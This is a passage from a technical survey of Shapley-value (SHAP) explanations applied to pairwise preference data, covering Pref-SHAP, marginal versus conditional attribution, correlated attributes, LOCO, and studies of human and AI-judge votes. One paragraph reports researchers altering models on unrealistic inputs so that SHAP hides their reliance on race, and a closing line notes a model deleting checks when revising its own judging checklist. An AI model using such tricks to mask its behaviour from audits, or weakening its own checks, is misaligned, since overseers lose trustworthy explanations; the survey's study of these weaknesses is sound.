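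The table shows the predictive results for the simulation and four real datasets. SpecR measures how close the results come to a complete ranking and equals 1 for perfectly rankable data.

| Data | Comparisons | AUC, general predictor | AUC, utility model | SpecR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-cluster simulation | 40,000 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Chameleon contests | 106 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Pokémon battles | 60,000 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
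| Tennis matches | 95,359 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Fashion website | 85,144 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The chameleon data records fights between 35 male dwarf chameleons. Earlier researchers had fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model and concluded that a taller casque, the crest on the head, and a larger patch on the flank helped the most. The utility explanations gave the same result. Pref-SHAP also identified a longer jaw than the opponent's as a disadvantage, a pattern that recurred in six different splits. However, Hu and colleagues held out only 10% of the fights for testing, about eleven, and each model's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.07 over five runs, so the finding about jaws is a hypothesis for further research.

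In the Pokémon battles, some types of creature have an advantage over others. Fire, for example, is weak against water. The utility explanations showed that type mattered, but not that speed did. Pref-SHAP showed both. In battles among four types, where only fire and water affect each other, it correctly ranked those two highest.

For the tennis matches from 1991 to 2017, Pref-SHAP linked winning to being older, taller and heavier than the opponent and to an earlier professional debut. A separate analysis linked Novak Djokovic's losses to shorter opponents, clay courts and indoor play. These results need more caution than the plots suggest, because the predictor's AUC was only 0.58, barely better than guessing, and we can learn little about tennis from even an exact explanation of such a weak predictor.

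None of these datasets contains votes on AI responses, and most record who won a fight or a match, not what a person preferred. The closest parallel is the fashion website data, where a garment that a visitor clicked counts as beating those the visitor only viewed. On that data, the general predictor gained 0.01 over the utility model. The data was also the most rankable of the five, so this result gives no reason to expect large gains wherever people choose between items. The general predictors for tennis and the website also used context, so any gain they made over the utility model may not be due entirely to cycles.

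No later study appears to have applied Pref-SHAP to votes on AI responses. Both *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* describe the usual model of such votes, which gives each response a score and predicts the vote from the difference. This assumes that responses can be ranked. An analyst can test the assumption by fitting a utility model and a general skew-symmetric predictor to the same votes and comparing their accuracy on held-out prompts. If the general predictor is no more accurate, the analyst has little reason to give up the utility model's simpler explanation.

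Applying Pref-SHAP to AI responses would require one change. The method would need to fill in the missing attributes of both responses together, using values from pairs that answered the same prompt. Hu and colleagues assume that the two items are independent draws from the same population, which is reasonable for randomly paired Pokémon. Two responses to one prompt are not independent, because the lengths of both depend on whether the prompt requests, for example, an essay or a date. If the method filled in their lengths separately, the predictor would often have to compare a three-page answer with a one-line answer, a pairing that rarely occurs in the data.

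## How correlated attributes share credit

Attributes of a response tend to occur together. Complete answers are usually longer, and regression analysts have measured how much bold text, lists and length overlap in Arena responses. When two attributes carry much of the same information, there are several defensible ways to divide the credit between them. Which division SHAP software produces depends on how it fills in unknown attributes, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes as often "the most consequential modelling choice".

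### Two ways to fill in a missing attribute

A predictor cannot run with an attribute missing, so SHAP has to fill in values for the attributes it treats as unknown. Always using the same value, such as zero, makes the result depend heavily on a choice that is often arbitrary, as Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of algorithms. Most methods therefore average the predictor's output over many substitute values.

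The marginal version takes these values from the whole background sample, whatever the known attributes are:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the known attributes and $X_{\bar S}$ for the unknown ones. The conditional version only uses values that are likely given the known attributes:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

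A background sample of four comparisons shows the difference.

| Comparison | Completeness difference | Length difference (hundreds of words) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 |

Suppose the software is explaining comparison 1 and treats length as unknown. The conditional version uses the length differences from comparisons 1 and 2, where the completeness difference is +1. Their average is +2. The marginal version uses all four length differences, which average 0. It therefore pairs a completeness difference of +1 with a length difference of −3, although no comparison in the sample has that combination. If the two attributes were independent, both versions would give the same answer.

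### A predictor that ignores length

Let $x_1$ be the completeness difference and $x_2$ the length difference, both standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. The predictor is $f(x) = x_1$, so it uses only completeness. In the comparison we want to explain, both differences equal 1.

| Known attributes | Worth, marginal version | Worth, conditional version |
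|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| completeness | 1 | 1 |
| length | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions give different results only when length alone is known. The marginal version fills in completeness with its overall average, 0. The conditional version fills in the completeness difference expected given the length difference, since a longer response is probably also more complete. For standardised normal variables, this is the correlation times the length difference, or 0.8 for a response that is one standard deviation longer.

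Averaging over the two orders of arrival, the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) = 0.6$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4$$

Completeness adds 1 in either order and length adds nothing, so their marginal values are 1 and 0. Length therefore gets 40% of the credit under one definition and none under the other, for the same predictor and comparison.

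Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional formula for any two standardised attributes with coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2 x_1 - \beta_1 x_2)$$

The formula for $\phi_2$ is the same with the subscripts swapped. If response A is more complete by 1 but shorter by 1, the values are 1.4 for completeness and −0.4 for length, so length counts against A even though the predictor ignores it. Over many comparisons, length would account for about 36% of the total mean absolute SHAP value.

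This is consistent with the null-player axiom, even though the predictor's formula doesn't use length. The axiom gives zero credit to an attribute that never changes the worths in the table, and in the conditional column, knowing the length raises the worth from 0 to 0.8.

### The case for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. They say an attribution should measure how the output changes when someone sets an input to a particular value. Setting one input does not alter the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. This argument concerns only the numbers that go into the predictor. Entering a larger word count does not lengthen the response, and the marginal version does not measure what would happen if the response were actually longer.

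Rozenfeld calls the conditional version fundamentally flawed because it treats correlation as causation. He shows that it gives the same result as averaging two causal versions of Shapley values, one assuming that completeness determines length and the other that length determines completeness. In the example, the first gives completeness 1 and length 0, and the second gives completeness 0.2 and length 0.8, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. But any Shapley value for two attributes is an average over the two orders in which they can be added, and these are the values for those two orders. An analyst can read the 0.8 as what knowing the length tells us about the prediction, without believing that length causes anything.

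The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the predictor on inputs that cannot occur. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. Similarly, a utility model of responses might have to score a two-word answer with ten bold phrases. Even where every combination is possible, the marginal version can rely heavily on very rare ones. With a correlation of 0.8 and a completeness difference of 2, it fills in a length difference below −1 about 16% of the time, but fewer than one in 100,000 real comparisons with that completeness difference would have one.

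A predictor's output for such inputs can be almost arbitrary, because it was fitted without any votes on them. Janzing and colleagues describe a case with two attributes that are each 0 or 1 and always equal. One predictor could return the first attribute and another the second, and they would agree on every comparison that occurs. The marginal version gives all the credit to whichever attribute the predictor returns, while the conditional version splits the credit equally between the two attributes for either predictor.

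*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes how earlier researchers deliberately exploited this weakness. They built models whose outputs for real people depended entirely on a sensitive attribute such as race, then altered the models' behaviour on unrealistic inputs until the Shapley values for that attribute fell to zero. Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise that sets inputs as the marginal version does but discards unrealistic combinations, which a separate classifier identifies. This still can't separate attributes that never differ. With the two equal attributes, only the matching combinations remain, so they again split the credit equally.

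The conditional version is also hard to estimate because it requires the distribution of every set of unknown attributes given every set of known ones, and few comparisons in the data match the known values exactly. Chen and colleagues review several approximations, such as assuming normality or training an additional model, and conclude that they are generally biased and hard to check. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that two current packages for conditional estimates, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established coverage, so a conditional ranking may look more precise than it is.

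### Choosing by purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the analyst's goal. The marginal version suits an analyst who wants to describe a particular model, while the conditional version suits one who wants to learn about the process behind the data.

In the first, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted which borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default far more than following the conditional one. This result is almost guaranteed mathematically, because the marginal value in a linear model is exactly how much the output changes when a feature moves to its average. But it shows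 that the conditional ranking would have led applicants to change features that the model barely used.

The second example uses gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some of the 40 used in the simulation. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 because it gave credit to genes the Lasso had dropped.

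Another fix is to replace the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs. With marginal Shapley values for both models, the Elastic Net also recovered more true genes than the Lasso. It took seconds to fit, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours. An analyst can therefore spread credit across correlated attributes when fitting the predictor instead of when explaining it.

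The marginal version suits a developer who uses the vote predictor as an automatic scorer and wants to know which attributes raise its scores. A researcher looking for attributes that help predict votes has more reason to use the conditional version, which spreads credit over correlated attributes. But the conditional version also credits attributes that voters ignore if those attributes are correlated with something voters care about.

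### What tree-SHAP settings compute

Many analysts never make this choice explicitly. The documentation of SHAP's explainer for tree models describes two methods, "interventional" and "tree_path_dependent". Since version 0.47, the default has been "auto", which uses the interventional method if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent method if not. Supplying this optional data can therefore change which quantity the software computes. To explain probabilities instead of raw outputs, the analyst must use the interventional method. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default.

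According to Chen and colleagues' survey, the interventional method computes marginal values exactly for the given background sample, while the path-dependent method gives a biased estimate of conditional values. When a tree splits on an unknown attribute, the path-dependent method follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

The path-dependent method's estimate can be far from the true conditional value. If no tree splits on length, knowing the length never changes the path, so length gets exactly zero credit. This would happen with trees that use only completeness, although the true conditional value in the worked example is 0.4. The path-dependent setting therefore doesn't reliably provide conditional values.

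### How the attribute list changes the ranking

Suppose a predictor uses one score for thoroughness, worth 0.6 in log-odds, and one for politeness, worth 0.3, so thoroughness ranks first. The analyst then replaces the thoroughness score with three nearly identical ones for completeness, coverage and level of detail. If the predictor splits the weight evenly among them, each is worth 0.2 and politeness ranks first, although the predictions barely change.

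The outcome depends on how the analyst fits the predictor. A Lasso might give one of the three scores the full 0.6 and the other two nothing, so one kind of thoroughness would rank first and the others last. The conditional version gives each score about 0.2 whether or not the predictor does this, because the three scores carry nearly the same information.

The attributes in real lists often overlap in this way. Li and colleagues' twelve attributes, for example, include both conciseness and repetition. An analyst who uses several attributes for style but only one for content will tend to rank each style attribute low, even if style as a whole matters a great deal.

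With conditional Shapley values, adding an attribute to the list can change the others' credit even if the predictor never uses the new one. In 2020, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit under conditional values, and the other features received relatively less. It received no credit under marginal values.

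In boosted trees, such as Li and colleagues' LightGBM predictor, the division of credit can also depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, point out that if two attributes carry nearly the same information, the one the first tree happens to use gets most of the credit and keeps its advantage. Retraining with another random seed can reverse the order, and they argue that either order is equally likely when the attributes are interchangeable. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

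Their paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its formulas for boosted trees depend on simplifying assumptions about how often each attribute appears in a split. But an analyst can easily run the check they recommend, which is to train the predictor with at least five seeds and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, they advise averaging the SHAP values over 25 or more models, which leaves interchangeable attributes roughly tied.

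### Grouped Shapley values

The analyst can avoid splitting the credit for thoroughness by treating its three scores as one player, so that they are always added or removed together. The group then receives 0.6 and ranks above politeness. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) gives the general formula, which is the usual Shapley formula with groups in place of single attributes.

A group's value isn't always the sum of its members' values. In the three-attribute example in the first section, correctness and completeness had a combined value of 0.983, and length had 0.217. If the analyst groups correctness and completeness as content, there are only two players. Content alone is worth 1.1, length alone 0.4 and both together 1.2, so

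$$\phi_{\text{content}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.2 - 0.4) = 0.95$$

$$\phi_{\text{length}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.2 - 1.1) = 0.25$$

Length's share rises from 18% to 21%, although the predictor and the comparison are unchanged. With three players, length is added first in a third of the orders and last in another third. With two players, it is added first in half the orders, and in those orders it gets credit for everything it shares with content.

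Grouping works best when the analyst chooses the groups before seeing any SHAP values, since a different grouping could change which group ranks first. Grouping also hides which member of a group matters, and it doesn't remove the overlap between groups. If one group covers formatting and another covers length, responses with many lists will still tend to be long, so the two groups will share credit just as two correlated attributes would.

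### Leaving an attribute out

A simpler measure avoids Shapley values altogether. The analyst fits the predictor with all attributes, refits it without one, and records how much worse the predictions become. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this LOCO, short for "leave out covariates". *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the same quantity conditional importance, which is easy to confuse with the conditional Shapley value. If $\mu$ is the best prediction of an outcome $Y$ from all attributes and $\mu_{-j}$ the best prediction without attribute $j$, then

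$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \mu_{-j})^2\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[(Y - \mu)^2\right]$$

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare LOCO with a Shapley value that divides the same gain in accuracy among the attributes. This Shapley value, like the Shapley shares of R-squared in the previous section, requires refitting models. To extend the earlier example, suppose a numerical outcome equals the completeness difference plus noise, and length again has a correlation of 0.8 with completeness. All figures are reductions in squared error.

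| Measure | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the attribute alone | 1 | 0.64 |
| Shapley share of the gain | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| LOCO | 0.36 | 0 |

Length alone predicts 64% as much as completeness does, since 0.8 squared is 0.64. Once completeness is in the model, length adds nothing, so its LOCO is zero. Each Shapley share is the average of the other two rows. LOCO correctly shows that length can be dropped, but it makes completeness look weak because length can replace most of it.

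Verdinelli and Wasserman show how misleading both measures can be when attributes are perfectly correlated. In their example, the outcome depends on $d$ attributes, the first with coefficient $\beta$ and each of the others with coefficient $\gamma$.

| What the outcome depends on | Relation between attributes | LOCO of the first | Shapley value of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | Independent | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
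| Only the first | Identical | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| Only the others | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the others | Identical | 0 | Can be large |

With ten identical attributes, the one that matters gets a tenth of its proper Shapley value and a LOCO of zero. In the last row, an attribute with no role in the outcome can get a large Shapley value. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that Shapley values divide credit among correlated attributes, but they reject some researchers' earlier claim that this solves the problem of correlation.

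Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer a normalised LOCO, which divides LOCO by the part of an attribute's variance that the other attributes can't predict. That part is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for completeness, so its normalised LOCO is 0.36/0.36 = 1, the square of its coefficient. The normalised LOCO for length is still 0. If two attributes are identical, the calculation gives 0/0. They think it is reasonable in that case to say that the attribute's importance can't be estimated from the data.

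In nonlinear models, normalising LOCO doesn't fully remove the effect of correlation. Another version computes what LOCO would be if the attribute were independent of the others, but like marginal SHAP, it requires predictions for combinations of attributes that rarely or never occur. In a simulation with large empty regions in the data, this version's value was much too low. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable option.

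Their analysis uses squared error and numerical outcomes, so the exact formulas don't carry over to a logistic model of votes. An analyst can still refit the model without an attribute and compare log loss on held-out prompts. Tree-based predictors need extra care because standard random forests underestimated the normalised LOCO in one of their simulations, and the error grew with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely corrected this.

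An analyst can also leave out several attributes at once. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one attribute, adding the attribute most correlated with it, and recalculating LOCO for the growing group. In the example, LOCO is 0.36 for completeness, 0 for length, and 1 for both together. The remaining 0.64 is information that either attribute can supply, and an analyst cannot tell from the votes which of the two it belongs to.

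## What SHAP analyses of human votes have found

The main SHAP analysis of votes on AI responses, by Li and colleagues, covered mathematical and logical questions and used twelve attributes that overlap heavily. They concluded that correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which rationale people preferred. Their study appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that ranks response attributes by SHAP value for human votes between generated texts. No comparable study seems to exist for votes between generated images, pieces of code or professional answers, so the evidence for any such ranking comes mostly from this one paper.

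### Twelve attributes, four sets of scores

The table paraphrases the definitions. It describes what a high score means, because the LLM judges had to give the best rationale the top score on every attribute.

| Attribute | A high score means that the rationale |
|---|---|
| Correctness | gets every step and answer right |
| Completeness | explains all the necessary steps and evidence |
| Informativeness | adds relevant, meaningful details |
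| Plausibility | sounds right, whether or not it is true |
| Conciseness | is as short as possible without losing information |
| Arithmetic accuracy | calculates correctly |
| Faithfulness | follows from the evidence provided or from what the model actually computed |
| Self-consistency | doesn't contradict itself |
| Source consistency | doesn't contradict the question |
| Hallucination | adds no information from outside the question |
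| Repetition | doesn't repeat itself needlessly |
| Grammar | is clear, well written and grammatical |

A judge given only a question and a rationale cannot score all of these equally well. Faithfulness, for example, depends partly on the model's actual computation, which the judge does not have access to.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B each produced a set of scores. For a fourth set, the paper's three co-first authors scored a random sample of rationales and averaged their scores for each attribute. They don't report how many rationales they scored or how often they agreed, and they list the small number of annotators as a limitation. It is also unclear whether they scored repetition in the same direction as the LLM judges.

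### The rankings

Li and colleagues fitted the predictor separately for each dataset and set of scores, and listed the five most influential attributes each time. The numbers in the table are ranks, and "neg" marks an attribute they describe as having a negative influence on the predicted preference.

| Attribute | Arena, GPT-4o | Arena, Gemini | Arena, OLMo | Arena, people | MT-Bench, GPT-4o | MT-Bench, Gemini | MT-Bench, OLMo | MT-Bench, people |
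|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Completeness | 4 | 3 | – | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Informativeness | 3 | 4 | 2 | – | 5 (neg) | 3 | 5 (neg) | 3 |
| Plausibility | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Conciseness | – | 5 (neg) | 5 | – | 4 (neg) | 4 | 4 | – |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 5 | – | – | 3 | – | 5 | – | – |
| Source consistency | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 (neg) | 5 (neg) |
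| Faithfulness | – | – | 3 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Self-consistency | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Repetition | – | – | – | 5 | – | – | – | – |

Correctness is the only attribute in all eight lists. If each list were a random draw of five attributes from twelve, an attribute would appear in about 3.3 lists on average. Completeness and informativeness each appear in seven, though informativeness has a negative sign in two of them. Plausibility appears in five, including every Arena list but only one MT-Bench list, so there is weaker evidence that it predicts preferences across datasets than there is for correctness or completeness.

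Changing the scorer affects the order of the attributes more than it affects which ones make the list. Two lists for the same dataset share 3.5 attributes on average, compared with about 2.1 for random lists. But on the Arena data, correctness ranks first with Gemini's and OLMo's scores, second with GPT-4o's and fourth with the human scores. The four lists for a dataset come from the same pool of votes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies.

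Hallucination and grammar never rank among the top five attributes. The responses may rarely have differed on either, so these rankings don't show that voters tolerate invented facts or bad grammar.

### Signs that depend on the scorer

On MT-Bench, informativeness counts in a response's favour when Gemini or the human annotators score the responses, and against it when GPT-4o or OLMo does. Conciseness counts against a response with GPT-4o's scores and in its favour with Gemini's or OLMo's. On the Arena data, Gemini's scores give the opposite result, and conciseness counts against a response.

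Overlap between attributes can produce such reversals without any disagreement about what voters like. Suppose completeness has a correlation of 0.30 with winning and informativeness one of 0.25, while the two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. In a linear regression on both standardised attributes, the weight for informativeness is

$$\frac{0.25 - 0.9 \times 0.30}{1 - 0.9^2} = -0.11$$

If another judge's informativeness scores correlate at 0.29 with winning, the weight is (0.29 − 0.27)/0.19 = +0.11. More informative responses win more often with either judge, but a difference of 0.04 in one correlation reverses the weight's sign. The weight measures what informativeness adds once completeness is known, which is very little here.

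A simple correlation would be positive with both judges. Li and colleagues preferred SHAP to correlations because it captures interactions among attributes and explains individual comparisons, but the top-five lists average over all comparisons, which hides both. A single "neg" label also hides cases in which an attribute helps some responses and hurts others. Showing correlations next to the SHAP values would let readers see which attributes still have a negative sign when considered alone. The paper's appendix comes close to this by plotting the difference between chosen and rejected rationales on each attribute.

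The negative sign for source consistency is the hardest to take at face value, since it would mean that people prefer answers that contradict the question. It might be explained by how scorers treat empty answers. In an example that Li and colleagues print in full, a rationale only restates the question, and GPT-4o gives it a perfect score for source consistency because it contradicts nothing. Rationales like this probably lose most of their comparisons despite that score. However, the negative signs came from OLMo's scores and the human scores, so this explanation needs to be checked against those.

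### Plausibility and correctness

Plausibility and correctness are separate by definition, since a wrong proof can sound more convincing than a correct one. The same printed example suggests that the judges did not distinguish between them.

It concerns an algebra question that neither rationale answers correctly. The chosen rationale contains an algebraic error, but GPT-4o missed the error and gave the rationale full marks on all twelve attributes. The rejected rationale, which only repeats the question, scored as follows.

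| Attributes | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, arithmetic accuracy | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Completeness, informativeness, faithfulness | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Plausibility | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Conciseness, repetition, hallucination, grammar, self-consistency, source consistency | 1.0 | 1.0 |

GPT-4o explained the plausibility score by calling the steps and the answer mathematically sound, although the definition of plausibility included an instruction to disregard truth. The correctness score recorded only that the answer looked right to GPT-4o, so both scores measured something like how convincing GPT-4o found the response.

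The two rationales differ on six attributes, each by at least 0.8, so a predictor cannot learn from this comparison which one decided the vote. If many comparisons look like this, how credit is divided among the six depends on small differences in the scores or on which attribute the first trees happen to use, as Caraker and colleagues warn. That may be why plausibility ranks first on MT-Bench with GPT-4o's scores and is missing from the other three lists.

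This kind of overlap also occurs outside rationales. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) scored responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, on features such as factuality, specificity and whether they had enough detail. Most features were positively correlated, partly because some measured similar qualities.

An analyst needs enough comparisons in which plausibility and correctness conflict to separate the two, such as a convincing wrong answer against a clumsy right one. Mathematical questions suit this well because the analyst can often check the final answer without a judge. Until someone separates the two attributes, it makes sense to treat them as one group. The data would then support the more modest conclusion that people tended to prefer rationales that a scorer found convincing and complete.

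### An unreported accuracy

Li and colleagues conclude that correctness, plausibility and completeness strongly drive human choices. They don't report how often their predictor picks the winner in comparisons it wasn't trained on, so readers can't judge whether "strongly" is justified. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report on more than 100,000 human comparisons of anonymous models, found that preference prediction stalled at 66% accuracy. If Li and colleagues' predictor did about as well, it would be wrong about a third of the votes, and the attribute ranking would partly explain those wrong predictions.

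The SHAP values also have no margins of error, which matters most for MT-Bench because it has only 80 questions. If an attribute decided the vote on one question in ten, a sample of 80 would contain eight such questions on average, but anywhere from 3 to 13 would be normal. The difference between second and fourth place could easily disappear with a different set of 80 questions. An analyst could estimate this uncertainty by resampling the questions with replacement, refitting the predictor each time and recording how often each attribute stays in the top five.

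The paper also doesn't say how the scores of two rationales enter the predictor, only that the attributes are the input features and the human preference is the target. The predictor might take the differences between the two rationales' scores, or it might take both sets of scores side by side, the approach that misranked the traits in the simulation by Hu and colleagues.

Alternatively, each rationale may have had its own row, with its twelve scores and a label for chosen or rejected. This would fit the paper's description of SHAP values as raising or lowering the likelihood that "a rationale" is preferred. The predictor would then have no information about the competing answer. Suppose that both answers are correct in 40 of 100 comparisons, both are wrong in 40, and exactly one is correct in 20, and that the correct answer always wins those 20. Of the 100 correct answers, 60 won, so a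 predictor that uses the correctness of one answer at a time gives each of them a 60% chance. A predictor that uses the difference in correctness can learn that a correct answer always beats a wrong one and that correctness doesn't matter in the other 80 comparisons. The two predictors would produce different SHAP values from the same votes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to mathematical and logical questions, and they leave open how the ranking might change for creative writing or common-sense reasoning. They also note that LLM judges can give different scores to the same text even when set to be deterministic, and that a judge's scores may favor certain styles. Their advice to use several judges and publish all the results is sound, since an analyst who used only GPT-4o would have reported plausibility as the top attribute in both datasets.

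### Elo ratings for single attributes

Li and colleagues also used the attribute scores to compare AI models. They did this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings gives the expected result:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Elo ratings use the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. Ordinarily, each human vote counts as a game, and the response the person preferred wins. For an attribute-specific rating, the response that scores higher on that attribute wins instead.

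GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-v1 ranked in the top three in both datasets, but their order varied by dataset and attribute. Claude-v1 did poorly on repetition in both datasets. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked above GPT-4 on self-consistency and arithmetic accuracy, although GPT-4 is generally considered the stronger model. All three models date from 2023, so these results don't show how current models compare.

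The attribute ratings summarize the LLM judges' assessments and don't use human votes. They can show that a model tends to repeat itself, but not that repetition loses it votes. They also don't account for the size of the gap between two scores, so 0.95 against 0.90 counts as a full win, just as 1.0 against 0 does.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead in arithmetic accuracy may depend on how the judges scored responses without calculations. In the printed example, GPT-4o gave the rejected rationale zero because it contained no calculations. If the judges often did this, GPT-3.5-Turbo might lead because it showed more of its working, rather than because it made fewer errors. An analyst could rule this out by comparing only pairs in which both responses contain calculations.

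Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues averaged the three judges' scores, although OLMo scored from 0 to 10 and the others from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't mention any rescaling. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini both score response A at 0.9 and B at 0.6, while OLMo gives A 7 and B 8. Without rescaling, the averages are 2.93 for A and 3.07 for B, so B wins even though two of the three judges scored A higher. If OLMo's scores are first divided by ten, A wins by 0.83 to 0.67.

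### Other studies of human preferences

*Preference learning in shades of gray*, by Oprea and Bâra, measured accuracy carefully on the HH-RLHF data but didn't publish a SHAP ranking of attributes. It tested ten language models on human choices between two responses, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. It then gave the models four measured features of each response in addition to the text: length, toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and similarity in meaning to the prompt. The best model's results are below.

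| Inputs | Accuracy on test pairs | Gain over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72% | – |
| Text and refusal | 74% | 2 points |
| Text and length | 75% | 3 points |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 77% | 5 points |
| Text and toxicity | 78% | 6 points |
| Text and all four features | 83% | 11 points |

The table doesn't support Oprea and Bâra's argument that the features are weak individually and help mainly by interacting. The separate gains add up to 16 points, more than the 11-point gain from using all four together, which suggests that the features overlap. But gains may also become harder to achieve as accuracy rises, so the table doesn't rule out interactions.

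The size of the improvement is surprising because chosen and rejected responses differed little in length, averaging 956 and 940 characters, and about 72% to 73% of each counted as refusals. The models could already read the full text, from which they could in principle infer both attributes. Other researchers should try to reproduce the gain before anyone relies on it.

The paper's methods section defines a SHAP value for each of the four features, but the published SHAP results cover only words in individual responses. Dividing the 11 points among the features with the Shapley formula requires the accuracy for all sixteen combinations of features, and the table has only six. Training the other ten versions would produce a Shapley ranking based on accuracy on held-out human choices, which the rationale study lacks.

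*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) uses Shapley values to measure which criteria best predict the overall score that an academic peer reviewer gives a paper. For every subset of criteria, the researchers fitted a function on training data and measured its prediction error on test data. The resulting Shapley values add up to the improvement over always predicting the average rating. The score for the paper's contribution accounted for 47% of that improvement. The reviewers rated individual papers rather than choosing between two AI responses. Also, a reviewer who likes a paper may raise its contribution score to match the overall verdict.

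One way to check a SHAP ranking is to ask people what mattered to them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the importance participants said they gave each feature of a decision with its SHAP importance in a model of their actual decisions. Surprisingly, the gap was largest for the participants whose responses were most stable. They used very few features but said that more were relevant. Participants who used many features also named several, so their accounts matched the SHAP values better. If voters on AI responses behave similarly, someone who always picks the correct answer may still mention tone and clarity when asked. A mismatch between that account and a SHAP ranking would not show which of the two was wrong.

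*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) used SHAP on ratings of 347 images. The researchers trained one random forest to predict the average human rating and another to predict the average AI rating, then compared each image feature's mean absolute SHAP value in the two models. Training separate models is a good way to keep human and AI preferences apart. The researchers used SHAP in addition to linear regression because the image features might be correlated, but SHAP doesn't remove that problem.

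*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) is closer to preference votes because it collected human preferences between pairs of generated images, but it used correlations instead of Shapley values. It examined aesthetics, artifacts, anatomical accuracy, composition, style and whether the image showed the requested objects. People's judgements of these attributes were much more closely related to one another than those of multimodal language models, which were much worse at judging some attributes, such as anatomical accuracy. In a SHAP study of image votes, attributes scored by humans would therefore overlap more and share more credit than attributes scored by an AI judge, so the choice of scorer could change the attribute ranking even if the votes stayed the same.

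### Shapley values for AI judges

Several studies apply Shapley values to the preferences of AI systems. Their results can resemble findings about people, especially when the systems learned from human votes, but they explain only the systems' outputs.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) studies reward models, which learn from preference data to score responses. It computes SHAP values for the differences in complexity and emotion between two responses, and for the identities of the models that wrote them. Without model identity, a predictor might attribute to complexity an advantage that a particular model has for other reasons. The study also combines related features into blocks and plots each block's SHAP value against the size of the difference, which shows direction and curvature that a ranking leaves out.

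*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) studies LLM judges that work through a checklist and accept a response only if it passes every check. This rule makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. For example, if a response fails three of ten checks, any one of the three is enough to reject it, so the three share responsibility for the rejection equally and the other seven get none. The study found that the content of the checklist largely determined how strict the judge was, while changing the judge model made a difference of only a few points. When a model revised its own checklist, it tended to delete the checks that came from labelled examples. A developer can use these Shapley values to decide which checks to keep, but they don't show how much people care about each one.

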